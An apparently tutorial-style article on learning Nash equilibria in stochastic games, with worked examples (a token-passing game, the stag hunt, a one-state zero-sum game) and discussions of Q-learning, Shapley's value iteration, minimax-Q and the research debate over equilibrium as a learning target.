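# Learning Nash equilibria in stochastic games with independent learners, Nash-Q methods and mean-field methods

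## Stochastic games and their equilibria

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. In each round, the players choose actions at the same time, each receives a reward, and the environment moves, partly by chance, from its current state to the next. For example, two firms play a stochastic game when they reset their prices every week, with last week's market shares as the state.

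*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. It includes one-shot games, which have a single state and a single round, and Markov decision processes, which have a single player and are the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers who study several agents learning side by side therefore use stochastic games as their standard setting. They usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

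Three families of algorithms try to learn Nash equilibria in stochastic games. Nash-Q methods solve a small game at every update. Independent learners update from their own rewards and ignore one another. Mean-field methods replace many opponents with their average behaviour. Much of this work modifies Q-learning, a single-agent algorithm.

### The model and a two-state example

A stochastic game consists of:

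- n players and a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions for each player, where a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one choice per player;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that play moves to state s′ after joint action a in state s;
- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward t rounds away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

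The discount factor γ can represent impatience or a probability 1 − γ that the game stops after any given round. With γ = 3/4, the game lasts four rounds on average under the second interpretation, and a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4.

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, presents a small two-player game that has proved surprisingly difficult for learning algorithms. Player 1 holds a token in state 1, and player 2 holds it in state 2. Only the holder has a choice, which is to keep the token or pass it to the other player. The discount factor is 3/4.

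| State | Holder's action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 holds) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (player 1 holds) | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 holds) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 holds) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 earns the most, 3 a round, while player 2 keeps the token. Player 2 earns 1 a round by keeping it but 3 each time the token arrives, so player 2 has a reason to send the token back if it expects to get it again soon.

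### Policies, values and Q-values

A stationary policy πᵢ gives player i's action probabilities in each state, regardless of the time or the history. In the token game, each player's stationary policy is a single number, the probability of sending, which is p for player 1 and q for player 2.

Write π for the policies of all players together. Player i's value in state s is its expected discounted reward when play starts there and everyone follows π. The Q-value of a joint action is the same quantity when the players take that joint action first and follow π from then on. Each determines the other:

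Qᵢ(s, a; π) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; π)

Vᵢ(s; π) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a; π)

A player's Q-value for a joint action is the player's immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is the average of the Q-values of its joint actions, weighted by the probability that the players choose each one. The players' Q-values at a state form the payoff table of a one-shot game, called the stage game at that state.

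Some papers, such as *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022), multiply every value by 1 − γ, which puts values on the same scale as single-round rewards. A value of 4 in the token game then becomes 1, so the same numerical error can mean different things in different papers.

### Best responses and equilibrium

When every other player's policy is fixed, player i faces a Markov decision process, because the other players' choices become part of the environment's randomness. A policy that maximises player i's value in that process is a best response. As Daskalakis and colleagues note, there is always a best response that is stationary and deterministic (it always picks the same action in a given state), even when player i may also condition on the whole history. Checking stationary deviations is therefore enough to test whether a set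 of stationary policies is an equilibrium.

The token game has four pairs of deterministic policies, and in each pair at least one player can gain by switching policies. The last column gives the switching player's value, before and after the switch, in the state where it holds the token.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching | Value before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | send | player 1, to keep | 0 → 4 |
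| keep | send | player 2, to keep | 0 → 4 |
| keep | keep | player 1, to send | 4 → 9 |
| send | keep | player 2, to send | 4 → 36/7 (about 5.14) |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first. No deterministic pair is stable, so any stationary equilibrium must involve randomization.

The probabilities come from a condition of indifference. A player who mixes two actions must find them equally good, or it would drop the worse one. Suppose player 1 mixes. Keeping for ever is worth 4, so V₁(1) = 4. Sending earns nothing now and ¾ V₁(2) later, and for that to equal 4, V₁(2) must be 16/3. Player 2's behaviour has to produce this number. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets 0 and is back in state 1, worth ¾ × 4 = 3 in total. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 plus ¾ × 16/3, which makes 7. Hence

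3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3, so q = 5/12.

The same steps for player 2 give V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. When player 1 sends, player 2 gets 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6; when player 1 keeps, player 2 gets ¾ × 16/3 = 4. So 6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, and p = 2/3.

In equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's probability depends only on the other's rewards, because it must make the other indifferent between their actions. No other stationary equilibrium exists. If either player chooses a pure action, the other has a strictly better pure reply, which leads back to the cases in the table above.

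In matching pennies, the standard example of a game that requires randomness, players randomise to hide their choice from an opponent who moves at the same moment. Here the players take turns in full view, and Zinkevich and colleagues call it surprising that such a game needs randomness. Randomness is needed because the token's value after it crosses depends on how the other player will treat it at every later visit, and under any deterministic policies at least one player would want to change.

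The equilibrium is also inefficient. If player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept, they would earn 9 and 6 from state 1, compared with 4 and 16/3 at equilibrium, and neither would be worse off from state 2. That arrangement is not an equilibrium, however, because player 2 would gain by deviating from it, and the equilibrium condition only rules out gains from unilateral deviations.

A stationary equilibrium, or Markov perfect equilibrium, is a set of stationary policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. A Nash equilibrium from only one starting state can rest on an empty threat. Suppose play always begins in state 1, player 1 always keeps the token, and player 2's policy is to send the token whenever it holds it. Player 1 earns 4 and would earn less by sending. Player 2 never receives the token, so it earns 0 and cannot change that. These policies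 are a Nash equilibrium from state 1, but if player 2 ever did receive the token, it would earn 4 by keeping it and nothing by sending it back each time. Requiring the equilibrium to hold from every state rules out such cases, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, treat this as one of the main attractions of the concept.

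They also prove a lemma that makes the condition easy to check. A player has no profitable deviation of any kind if and only if it cannot gain by changing its action once, in any state, and then returning to its policy. So at a stationary equilibrium, the players' action probabilities in each state form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game there.

Learning algorithms seldom land on an equilibrium exactly, and exploitability measures how far off they are:

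exploitability(π) = max over players i and states s of [ best-response value of i in s − Vᵢ(s; π) ]

Exploitability is the most that any player could gain by changing only their own policy, and it is zero exactly at a stationary equilibrium. Policies with exploitability at most ε form an ε-approximate equilibrium. If both players in the token game toss a fair coin each time, each has a value of 3.5 when holding the token. Always keeping it would raise that value to 4, so the exploitability is 0.5. Some papers add up the players' gains instead of taking the largest, or average over starting states. Averaging can hide the empty threat described above.

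### Q-learning with a single agent

Let player 2 always keep. Player 1 now faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best achievable Q-values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An agent that knows the rewards and transitions can solve this equation by value iteration, which repeatedly puts the current guess of the values into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. The right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most δ everywhere, their maxima also differ by at most δ, the rewards cancel, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γδ. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution.

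When player 2 always keeps, player 1's true state values are 9 and 12. If both estimates start at 0, the first sweep gives 1 and 3, and the second gives 2.25 and 5.25. The larger of the two errors falls from 12 to 9 to 6.75, so each sweep multiplies it by 3/4. Player 1's better action is to send, but the estimates favor keeping after the first sweep and only favor sending after the second.

Q-learning does the same without knowing the rewards or the transitions. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

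Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new sample. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The step sizes for each entry must also have an infinite sum, so that the agent can recover from any initial values, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. A step size of 1/k at the k-th visit to an entry satisfies both conditions.

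Later proofs of the same result use stochastic approximation, the general theory of updates driven by noisy samples. The expected value of each sample is exactly what a sweep of value iteration would compute, so on average the updates shrink the error, and the decreasing step sizes average out the noise. The agent can follow any policy, even a poor one, as long as it keeps visiting every state-action pair.

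Both facts require rewards and transitions that stay fixed. If player 2 changes from always keeping to always sending, player 1's correct Q-values in state 1 change from 7.75 for keep and 9 for send to 4 for keep and 2.25 for send. Player 1's better action is then keep instead of send, although the rules of the game are the same. If player 2 is also learning, it can make such changes constantly.

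### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

Shapley's 1953 result covered two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. His games had a non-zero chance of ending at every step. He proved that every such game has a value and that both players have stationary optimal strategies (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). His proof uses a contraction much like the one above.

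Existence results for general-sum games came a decade later. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that a stationary equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, states and actions, and allowed each player its own discount factor. His motivating example was n firms competing repeatedly for a market. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, extended the result to infinite but compact action sets with continuous payoffs, in games that stop at each step with at least some fixed positive probability.

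Fink starts with any policies x for all players. With the others held at x, each player has a one-player problem, a contraction with a single solution, so x determines each player's best achievable values. Let φ(x) be the set of all policies that attain those values against x. An equilibrium is an x that belongs to φ(x), since everyone is then already playing a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such an x if the space of policies is closed, bounded and convex (any blend of two policies is again a policy), every φ(x) is non-empty and convex, and φ has a closed graph (limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting policies). Fink shows that these conditions hold. The policies must be allowed to be random because deterministic policies do not form a convex set, and the token game shows what goes wrong when only deterministic policies are allowed. With random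 policies at p = 2/3 and q = 5/12, both players are indifferent everywhere, so φ(x) contains every policy, including x.

The proof gives no method for finding x. The contraction applies to values with the policies held fixed, and φ itself need not be a contraction. In the token game, if the players start from any pair of deterministic policies and both repeatedly switch to their best responses, they cycle through the four rows of the table forever.

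Deng and colleagues replace the set φ(x) with a single-valued update. In each state it raises the probability of every action that does better than the state's current value:

new πᵢ(s, aᵢ) = [ πᵢ(s, aᵢ) + g(aᵢ) ] / [ 1 + Σ g(bᵢ) ], with g(aᵢ) = max(0, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) − Vᵢ(s; π))

Here Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) averages over the other players' actions, and the sum runs over all of player i's actions bᵢ. When both players always send, player 1's value is 0 and keeping once would bring 1, so the update raises its probability of keeping from 0 to 1/2. The update leaves π unchanged exactly when π is a stationary equilibrium, and because the update is continuous, Brouwer's simpler fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a π exists. Continuity is much weaker than contraction, however. The paper bounds the factor by which the update can stretch the distance between two sets of policies. For the token game the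 bound is 16,896, while a contraction needs a factor below 1. The true factor may be far smaller, but the proof gives no reason to expect that repeating the update leads to equilibrium.

### What it can mean for learning to converge

A claim that an algorithm converges may concern values or policies, and the two are connected. For value iteration in which the players play an equilibrium of the current stage games at every sweep, Zinkevich and colleagues show that if two successive value tables differ by at most ε, the latest policies form an approximate equilibrium with error at most εγ/(1 − γ). This bound is 3ε at a discount factor of 3/4 and 99ε at 0.99, so players can still have a sizeable incentive to deviate when the values have almost stopped changing. The values may also never settle. On the token game, this procedure never approaches the equilibrium values when started from zero.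 Even a learner with nearly perfect Q-values may act wrongly. At equilibrium, keep and send are both worth 4 to whoever holds the token, so a learner that picks the action with the larger estimate will always keep or always send, depending on tiny errors in its estimates.

Last-iterate convergence means that the current policies approach equilibrium, while average convergence requires only that the average of all policies played so far does, so the current policies may cycle forever. In matching pennies, cycling between heads and tails can average to the equilibrium, which plays each side with probability 1/2. In the token game, best responses that spend equal time on each row of the table average to p = q = 1/2, which is closer to equilibrium than any of the rows but still has an exploitability of 0.5.

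With several states, an "average" policy can mean different things. Player 1 could toss a coin in every round to choose between keeping and sending, or toss it once at the start and then always keep or always send. If player 2 always keeps, the first policy is worth 8 from state 1 and the second is worth 6.5. A theorem about average policies therefore needs to define the average, and someone who wants to deploy the result needs to know how to play it.

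Results also differ in how close to equilibrium learners are guaranteed to get, and how fast. Convergence with probability 1, as for Q-learning, holds in the limit and gives no bound on the number of rounds. Other theorems guarantee an ε-approximate equilibrium after a stated number of samples, and some guarantee only that play ends up in a neighbourhood of equilibrium whose size depends on the step size or the amount of exploration.

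A game may also have more than one equilibrium. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives an example in which two players each name a fruit, apple or banana, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Both naming apple is an equilibrium, and so is both naming banana. If one learner settles on apple and the other on banana, both policies have converged, but the pair earns nothing.

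## Why learning algorithms aim at a Nash equilibrium

Most learning algorithms for stochastic games aim at a Nash equilibrium, even though two learners who settle on different equilibria can receive no reward. There are good reasons for this choice, and researchers have debated them for over twenty years.

### The case for equilibrium

"Earn as much as possible" is a definite goal for a single player but not for several, because what a policy earns then depends on what the other players do. Young (2016), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, points out that an agent in a game can only optimise given the behaviour of the other agents. When every agent does this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, and Fink's theorem guarantees that every finite discounted game has one in stationary policies.

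Nash equilibrium also matches the accepted solutions in two simpler cases. With one player, it is an optimal policy, which Q-learning can find. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium policy is a minimax policy, which secures the highest payoff the player can guarantee against any opponent. A general method for finding Nash equilibria would therefore solve both cases.

Self-interested learners can also settle at an equilibrium. Under any other set of policies, at least one player could do better by changing its policy, and a learner that discovers this will change. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, call Nash equilibrium the central concept of stability in a stochastic game. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also give stability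 as the reason to design algorithms around equilibria. But this argument only covers learners that stop changing their policies, and players in the token game who keep switching to their best responses never stop.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave the argument some support in 1993 for repeated games, in which the same one-shot game recurs in every round. They showed that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the players are perfectly rational and their forecasts never rule out anything the others might do. The condition on forecasts is very demanding. Young and Dean Foster later proved that rational players who know only that their opponents' payoffs lie somewhere in an interval may never learn to predict one another or reach an equilibrium, and are certain to fail if the interval is small enough.

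### Rationality and convergence

In 2001, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso made two demands of a learning algorithm:

- **Rationality:** if the other players' policies converge to stationary policies, the learner converges to a best response to them.
- **Convergence:** the learner always converges to some stationary policy.

Each demand is easy to meet alone. In the token game, a player who always sends the token has a settled policy, but against an opponent who does the same, that player earns 0 and would earn 4 by keeping the token. Q-learning finds a best response to an opponent whose policy is fixed, but two Q-learners facing each other may not settle.

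No algorithm can be both rational and convergent against every opponent. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) explains that Bowling and Veloso therefore asked for convergence only in self-play, where every player runs the same algorithm. Convergence then means that every policy settles, so each player ends up facing stationary opponents. Rationality makes each policy a best response to the others, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

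Bowling and Veloso's WoLF algorithm provably meets both demands in repeated games with two players and two actions, if the players can observe each other's action probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* (2007) extended this to repeated games with any number of players and actions, where players observe only the actions themselves. AWESOME first computes an equilibrium of the one-shot game, then plays in blocks of rounds. It keeps to the equilibrium while the other players seem to be doing the same. If they seem to be playing some other fixed strategy, it switches to a best response. If their behaviour changes between blocks, it restarts from scratch. The blocks grow longer and the tests stricter, so that chance fluctuations eventually stop causing restarts.

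Conitzer and Sandholm call the two demands minimal. An algorithm that meets both is not necessarily good, but they would not be satisfied with one that failed either. Powers and colleagues think the demands leave out too much. The demands offer no protection if even one opponent is neither stationary nor a copy of the learner, so a clever opponent may be able to exploit an algorithm that meets both. They also apply only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about play over a finite time.

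### Choosing among equilibria

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected to making Nash equilibrium the goal when extending Q-learning to games with mixed interests. They accepted the results for zero-sum games and for team games, in which all players receive the same reward. They argued, among other things, that an equilibrium policy has "no prescriptive force". In a general game, it is only known to be a good choice if everyone else plays the same equilibrium, whereas a minimax policy comes with a guarantee against any opponent.

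The stag hunt, a standard coordination game, shows the difficulty. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In another equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and earns 3 on average. If player 1 aims for the stag equilibrium and player 2 for the hare equilibrium, player 1 earns 0, and either player would have earned more by switching alone. Computing every equilibrium would not have helped, because neither player would know which one the other would play.

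This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Let u be player 1's payoff, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from x to x′, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Player 2 wants u to be low and cannot gain by switching from y′ to y, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), and therefore u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Exchanging the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so all four combinations of these strategies have the same payoff. The pair (x′, y) is then also an equilibrium, because x′ does as well against y as the best reply x, and y does as well against x′ as the best reply y′. Two learners who choose different equilibria are therefore still at an equilibrium, and each earns what it expected.

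In a stochastic game the ambiguity also affects earlier states. If a stag hunt awaits in the next state, reaching that state is worth 4 or 3 depending on the equilibrium, and a learner has to pick one of these numbers to update its Q-values. Shoham and colleagues argued that players would need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and that it is then unclear why they should use learning to coordinate. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof assumes that all copies of their algorithm compute the same equilibrium at the start. They consider this natural for players who share an algorithm, but also suggest that each copy could draw an equilibrium at random after every restart, so that the copies sometimes choose the same one.

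Learners may also settle on an equilibrium without any such device, though not necessarily the best one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses noisy independent learners in a stag hunt whose two equilibria are worth 4 and 3. When the noise is very small, the learners spend almost all their time (probability 0.99995) at the equilibrium worth 3, and more training would not change this. In the table above, hunting stag is better only if the other player does so at least three times out of four, so hare is the safer choice.

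### Teaching other learners

A learner can also do better than equilibrium by influencing what the others learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate this with a repeated game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns more from Down whatever the column player does, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is Down and Left, which pays the row player 2 and the column player 1. But if the row player keeps choosing Up, a column player who is paying attention will learn to choose Right. Their payoffs then rise to 3 and 2 because the row player does not play its best response.

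Teaching can also be hostile. In the game of chicken, two players who both yield get 2 each, and two who both dare get 0. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Against an opponent who learns to best-respond, the most profitable policy is to keep daring until the opponent learns to yield. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, notes that this policy fails when both players use it.

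Even in zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy can score lower than trying to predict the opponent. An equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against everyone. Shoham and colleagues cite a 2005 rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants, whose winner attributed his success to reading his opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, reply that what matters is whether the whole population plays roughly as an equilibrium predicts, not how the winner played. They add that in a large population, where players meet a new random partner every round and rarely meet the same one again, a player gains almost nothing from teaching, that is, from influencing how opponents play, so simply best-responding is close to optimal.

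### Strategies that depend on history

Teaching works because players react to what happened earlier. If policies may depend on the whole history of play, there are many more equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other does, so when the game is repeated, the only stationary equilibrium is for both to defect in every round.

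Now suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects in every round after that. With a discount factor of 3/4, continued cooperation is worth 3 × 4 = 12. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + 3 = 8. Cooperation is therefore also an equilibrium.

According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, similar threats can sustain virtually any feasible combination of average payoffs in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player gets at least the amount it could guarantee for itself. Nobody gains by deviating from the agreed plan, because the others can punish a deviator by holding it down to about that amount. In the prisoner's dilemma the guaranteed amount is 1, so one player can get much more than the other in equilibrium. For example, if player 1 defects in every second round and player 2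 always cooperates, they average 4 and 1.5.

Young therefore calls convergence to the payoffs of some repeated-game equilibrium a very easy test to pass. Most algorithms look for stationary equilibria instead, which are simpler and still always exist. Conitzer and Sandholm add that playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however the players discount or average their rewards.

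The restriction can lower a learner's payoff. Powers and colleagues consider a learner facing tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. A learner that treats its opponent as stationary will always defect and earn about 1 per round, while always cooperating would earn 3. Whether a policy is stationary depends on what the state includes. If the state records both players' last actions, tit-for-tat is stationary.

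### What question does convergence answer?

Shoham and colleagues thought that these difficulties all arose because researchers had not said what problem their algorithms were meant to solve. In 2003 they described four research agendas they considered coherent, and in 2006 they added a computational one.

| Agenda | Question | Role of Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can learning serve as a method for computing equilibria? | The answer to compute |
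| Descriptive | How do people and other natural agents learn among other learners? | A prediction to test |
| Distributed control | How should one designer program many agents with a shared goal? | Little, since the agents are not free to deviate |
| Equilibrium | Which learning rules are best responses to one another? | It applies to the learning rules themselves |
| Agent design | Which learning rule earns most against a given class of opponents? | Not a goal in itself |

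In 2003 they favoured agent design, and placed minimax-Q, the zero-sum version of Q-learning, in that category. Work on team games probably belonged under distributed control. As far as they could tell, Nash-Q and its successors fit none of the agendas.

The replies accepted much of this criticism. Fudenberg and Levine agreed that there had been "a rush to equilibrium". As economists, they cared most about the descriptive agenda, especially about when play comes to resemble an equilibrium. They had little use for the equilibrium agenda, because it assumes that the learning rules start out in equilibrium and doesn't explain why they would. On the computational agenda, Sandholm (2007) noted in *Perspectives on multiagent learning* that direct algorithms are often more efficient than learning, and that learning is most useful when the rules of the game are unknown or no direct algorithm exists.

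Stone objected that all of these agendas relied too heavily on game theory. A simulated robot soccer player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes ten decisions per second, and he saw little hope of finding any kind of equilibrium in such a game. Yang and colleagues credit game-theoretic algorithms for two-player zero-sum games with since beating top human players at Go, poker and Stratego. But in these games an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent does, and it does not matter which equilibrium each player selects. These successes therefore do not resolve the objection about games with mixed interests.

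Prasad and colleagues, who study games with mixed interests, present their results as significant for readers who accept the equilibrium agenda. Garrido-Merchán considers the critique still unanswered in 2026. He adds that designers usually want something other than equilibrium, such as welfare, fairness or robustness, and recommends that researchers state their target and choose a measure that matches it. For teams whose members act separately, he suggests pairing agents from different training runs, which would expose the kind of mismatch seen in the stag hunt.

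### Rival targets

In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. If a coin decides who dares and who yields in chicken, each player earns 2 on average, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium where both randomise independently. Amy Greenwald and colleagues built this idea into a version of Q-learning. Shoham and colleagues objected that the agents may have no such signal when they actually play.

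A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, since it only requires that no player gains by ignoring the signal and committing to one action in advance. Suppose a signal tells both players in rock-paper-scissors to play the same shape, with each shape equally likely. A player who always plays rock still averages 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock could play paper and win.

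Some researchers aim for low regret instead. A player's regret for an action is how much better it would have done by playing that action in every past round, with the other players' actions unchanged. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed regret matching, in which a player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. This removes the player's average regret in the long run, whatever the opponents do. If every player uses regret matching, the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Young finds this set significant because it describes average behaviour under many learning rules.

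Fudenberg and Levine also worked on learning rules of this kind, partly because they hoped that a rule that serves a player well would also accurately describe how people learn. However, regret takes the other players' actions as given, so it ignores the possibility of teaching them. Against tit-for-tat, a low-regret learner ends up defecting. In *A Hierarchy of Prescriptive Goals for Multiagent Learning*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman treat low regret as the starting point of a series of more ambitious goals, which leads towards the payoffs achievable by agents that could also guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

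Powers and colleagues prefer to aim for good play against a chosen class of opponents, which fits the agent-design agenda. Their learner must do nearly as well as possible against any opponent in the class, and it must do well against copies of itself. Against anyone else, it must earn nearly as much as it could guarantee itself. They proved that their algorithms meet these conditions in repeated games when the class consists of stationary opponents or of opponents that react only to a bounded number of recent rounds. The designer has to guess in advance which kind of opponent the learner will meet, but the guarantee against everyone else limits the damage if the guess is wrong.

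## Zero-sum games, Shapley's value iteration and minimax-Q

Because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, a learner can use the value of each stage game in its updates without choosing among equilibria. Shapley used this fact in 1953 to compute equilibrium values, and Michael Littman used it in 1994 to learn them.

### Shapley's operator

Player 1 chooses action a, player 2 chooses action b, and player 2 pays player 1 the reward r(s, a, b). Write the payoffs of a one-shot game as a table M, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. Its minimax value is

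val[M] = max over x of min over b of Σₐ x(a) M(a, b)

where x is a probability distribution over the rows. Player 1 picks the mixture whose worst column is as good as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, player 2 also has a mixture that holds player 1 to exactly this amount.

Single-agent value iteration replaces the value of each state with the best Q-value there. Shapley's operator T replaces it with the minimax value of the stage game:

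(Tv)(s) = val[ r(s, ·, ·) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, ·, ·) v(s′) ]

If Shapley's value iteration starts from a guess of zero in every state, the first sweep gives the value of the one-round game, the second gives the value of the two-round game, and so on. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes the method as backward induction from the edge of an infinite horizon.

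The sweeps converge because T is a contraction. The proof uses the fact that if corresponding entries of two payoff tables M and M′ differ by at most δ, then val[M] and val[M′] also differ by at most δ. To see this, let x be player 1's best mixture for M. Against any column, x earns at least val[M] in M. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it earns at least val[M] − δ in M′. Player 1's best mixture for M′ does no worse than x, so val[M′] ≥ val[M] − δ. Swapping the tables gives val[M] ≥ val[M′] − δ.

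If two guesses v and w differ by at most d in any state, the payoffs in their stage games at each state differ by at most γd, because the rewards cancel and leave γ times an average of the differences between v and w. The minimax values then also differ by at most γd. So T shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its size, and repeating it converges to a unique fixed point v\*. After n sweeps, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. Shapley's own games have no discounting but stop after each round with probability at least σ, so the factor is 1 − σ (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*).

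It remains to show that v\* is the value of the game. Suppose player 1 plays its optimal mixture for the stage game at v\* in every state. Consider first a game that stops after t rounds, when player 1 receives v\* for the state it has reached. In the last round, player 1's mixture guarantees at least v\*(s) from any state s, because v\* is a fixed point. By backward induction, player 1 is also guaranteed at least v\*(s) from the start. The original game differs from this one only after round t, and discounting reduces the difference to at most a constant times γᵗ. This bound goes to zero as t grows, so the stationary policy guarantees v\*(s) against every opponent, even one whose play depends on the whole history. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 cannot guarantee more.

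Fink's existence proof for general-sum games uses a contraction that holds only while the policies are fixed. In the zero-sum case, T is a contraction even though it updates both players' policies at every sweep.

### A game with one state

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, play again | −1, play again |
| **Down** | −1, play again | 1, game ends |

The numbers are player 1's rewards, and the discount factor is 1/2. If v is the current guess of the game's value, the stage game has payoffs 3 + v/2 and −1 + v/2 in the top row, and −1 + v/2 and 1 in the bottom row. No deterministic choice is stable, and the usual formula for a two-by-two game without a stable cell (the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, divided by the diagonal sum minus the other sum) gives

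Tv = (2 + 3v/2 − v²/4) / (6 − v/2)

| Sweep | Value | Player 1's probability of Up | What this policy guarantees if played forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.314 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.448 | 0.309 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 0.454 | 0.308 | 0.455 |
| Limit | 0.456 | 0.307 | 0.456 |

Setting Tv = v gives v² − 18v + 8 = 0, whose relevant root is 9 − √73, about 0.456. Each sweep reduces the error to about 26% of its previous size, although the proven bound is 50%. Near equilibrium play, the game continues with probability 0.52, and the estimate of future value matters only if it continues, so each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.52 × 1/2.

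The last column gives the value of a fixed policy when player 2 plays a best response to it. Even the policy from the first sweep, which is based only on immediate rewards, guarantees 0.4.

### Minimax-Q

Shapley's iteration needs the rewards and transition probabilities. Littman's 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed this requirement, as Q-learning does for a single agent. The learner keeps a table Q(s, a, b) with an entry for every joint action, a value V(s) and a policy π(s, ·). Littman initialized all Q and V values to 1 and the policy to uniform.

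1. With probability 0.2 (in Littman's experiment) the learner picks an action uniformly at random, to explore. Otherwise it draws one from π(s, ·).
2. It observes its reward r, the opponent's action b and the next state s′.
3. It updates one entry: Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].
4. It solves the stage game at s again, which gives a new π(s, ·) and a new V(s).
5. It reduces the step size α.

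Step 4 is a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities π(s, a) and a number v:

maximise v, subject to Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a, b) ≥ v for every b, with probabilities that are non-negative and sum to 1.

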